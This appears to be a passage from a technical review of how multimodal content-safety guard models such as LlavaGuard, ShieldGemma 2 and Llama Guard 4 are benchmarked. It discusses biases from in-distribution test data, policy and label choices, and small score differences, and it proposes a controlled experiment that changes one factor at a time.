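*LLaVAShield* reports the most lopsided result. On MMDS, the project's own set of dialogues, the published rates imply that LLaVAShield caught 156 of the 170 dialogues in which the user's side was unsafe, with no false positives, while Llama Guard 4 caught 13. The test dialogues were separate from the training dialogues but came from the same collection, so LLaVAShield had already learned what dialogues in that collection look like and how its labels separate safe from unsafe.

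The format of the dialogues may also have affected the scores. *LLaVAShield* reformatted them to suit each moderation tool, and Llama Guard 4's F1 on the user side was only 14%. *SingGuard* reports 55% for the older Llama Guard 3 Vision on requests from the same dataset, although Llama Guard 4 does better on most other tests. A different conversion might have given Llama Guard 4 a higher score.

Google's internal test gives ShieldGemma 2 a similar advantage. The team generated the test images with the same kind of pipeline that produced the model's synthetic training images, starting from the policy and a list of topics. The test has about 500 images per policy, which is enough to show a real lead, but much of that lead may be specific to images from this pipeline.

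Google's team tested its guard under its own policy, which is defensible because a test under someone else's labels can penalise a guard for following its instructions. The team gave rival guards the same policy and also ran LlavaGuard under its original one. Helff and colleagues similarly included a test of another image guard, ImageGuard, under its default policy.

Using the same policy for every guard solves only part of the problem. ShieldGemma 2 was trained on thousands of examples for each of Google's rules, while the other guards received those rules only in the prompt. Google also never tested ShieldGemma 2 under LlavaGuard's policy with matching labels, which would have shown how well it handles unfamiliar rules. A fairer comparison would use a policy new to both guards, with the policy and labels written by people who built neither.

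Developers who test their own guard do not always report higher scores than outside testers using the same data. In the table of reruns, GuardReasoner-VL-3B's developers reported a higher score than Wang and colleagues on two tests and a lower score on three. The choice of test data and labels seems to affect scores more than who runs the guard.

Human checks also need independent judges. Helff and colleagues asked people to review LlavaGuard's assessments of images from several datasets, and the reviewers agreed with 88% of its safety ratings. But people who first see a verdict and a plausible explanation may agree with the verdict more readily than people who judge the image on their own.

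Unusually, Panchal and colleagues state that their results have a direct conflict of interest and need outside validation. KidsNanny's lead over LlavaGuard is also small, at 858 correct verdicts against 847, and could easily be due to chance. The 11-image lead would be statistically significant only if there were no more than about 31 images that just one of the two systems got right. KidsNanny made 196 errors and LlavaGuard 207, so they would have to share nearly all their errors, which seems unlikely for such different systems.

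### Changing one factor at a time

A small experiment could explain the reversal between LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2. The evaluator would start with fixed releases of both guards, the 1,054 UnsafeBench images, the original labels, and each guard's own policy, prompt and decision rule. The evaluator would then change one of these while keeping the others fixed.

| Factor to change | What stays fixed | New guard run needed? |
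|---|---|---|
| Nothing (repeat the run) | Everything | Yes |
| Labels | Images and verdicts | No |
| Choice of images | Labels and verdicts on the images kept | No |
| Threshold | Images, labels and scores | No |
| Policy text | Prompt format, images and labels | Yes |
| Prompt format | Policy text, images and labels | Yes |
| Release of the guard | All inputs and the decision rule | Yes |

The repeated run measures how much the result varies by chance. The evaluator should save the guard's raw answer and score for every image, so that the next three rows require only new calculations. Testing the policy text and the prompt format in separate rows would resolve the question that Google's test left open.

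Recall and FPR should accompany every F1 score, since new labels also change the share of unsafe images, which affects F1. Listing the images whose verdict or label changed would also help. If most of LlavaGuard's extra false positives under Google's labels show ordinary nudity, the difference comes from policy. If they have no sexual content under any definition, the guard has misidentified their content.

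Changing one factor at a time can miss factors that work together. Google's policy text should help most when the labels also follow Google's policy, and it could lower the score under the original labels. The evaluator therefore needs all four combinations of policy and labels. Published results for LlavaGuard on sexual images cover three of them:

| Policy given to LlavaGuard | Original labels | Google's labels |
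|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's own | 84.6% | 37.8% |
| Google's | Not tested | 42.1% |

The two columns come from different selections of images, so even the published scores are only roughly comparable. Running all four combinations of policy and labels on the same images would make the scores directly comparable and fill the gap in the table. ShieldGemma 2 needs the same four runs, including one that pairs LlavaGuard's policy with labels made under that policy if the evaluator wants to test both guards on unfamiliar rules.

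At the speeds that Panchal and colleagues measured on a single consumer graphics card, LlavaGuard would take about 73 minutes to classify all 1,054 images and ShieldGemma 2 about 20. Labeling the images would take more work. Google's image-by-image labels would cover only some of them, so several annotators would have to judge the rest under Google's policy, without seeing the original labels or either guard's classification.
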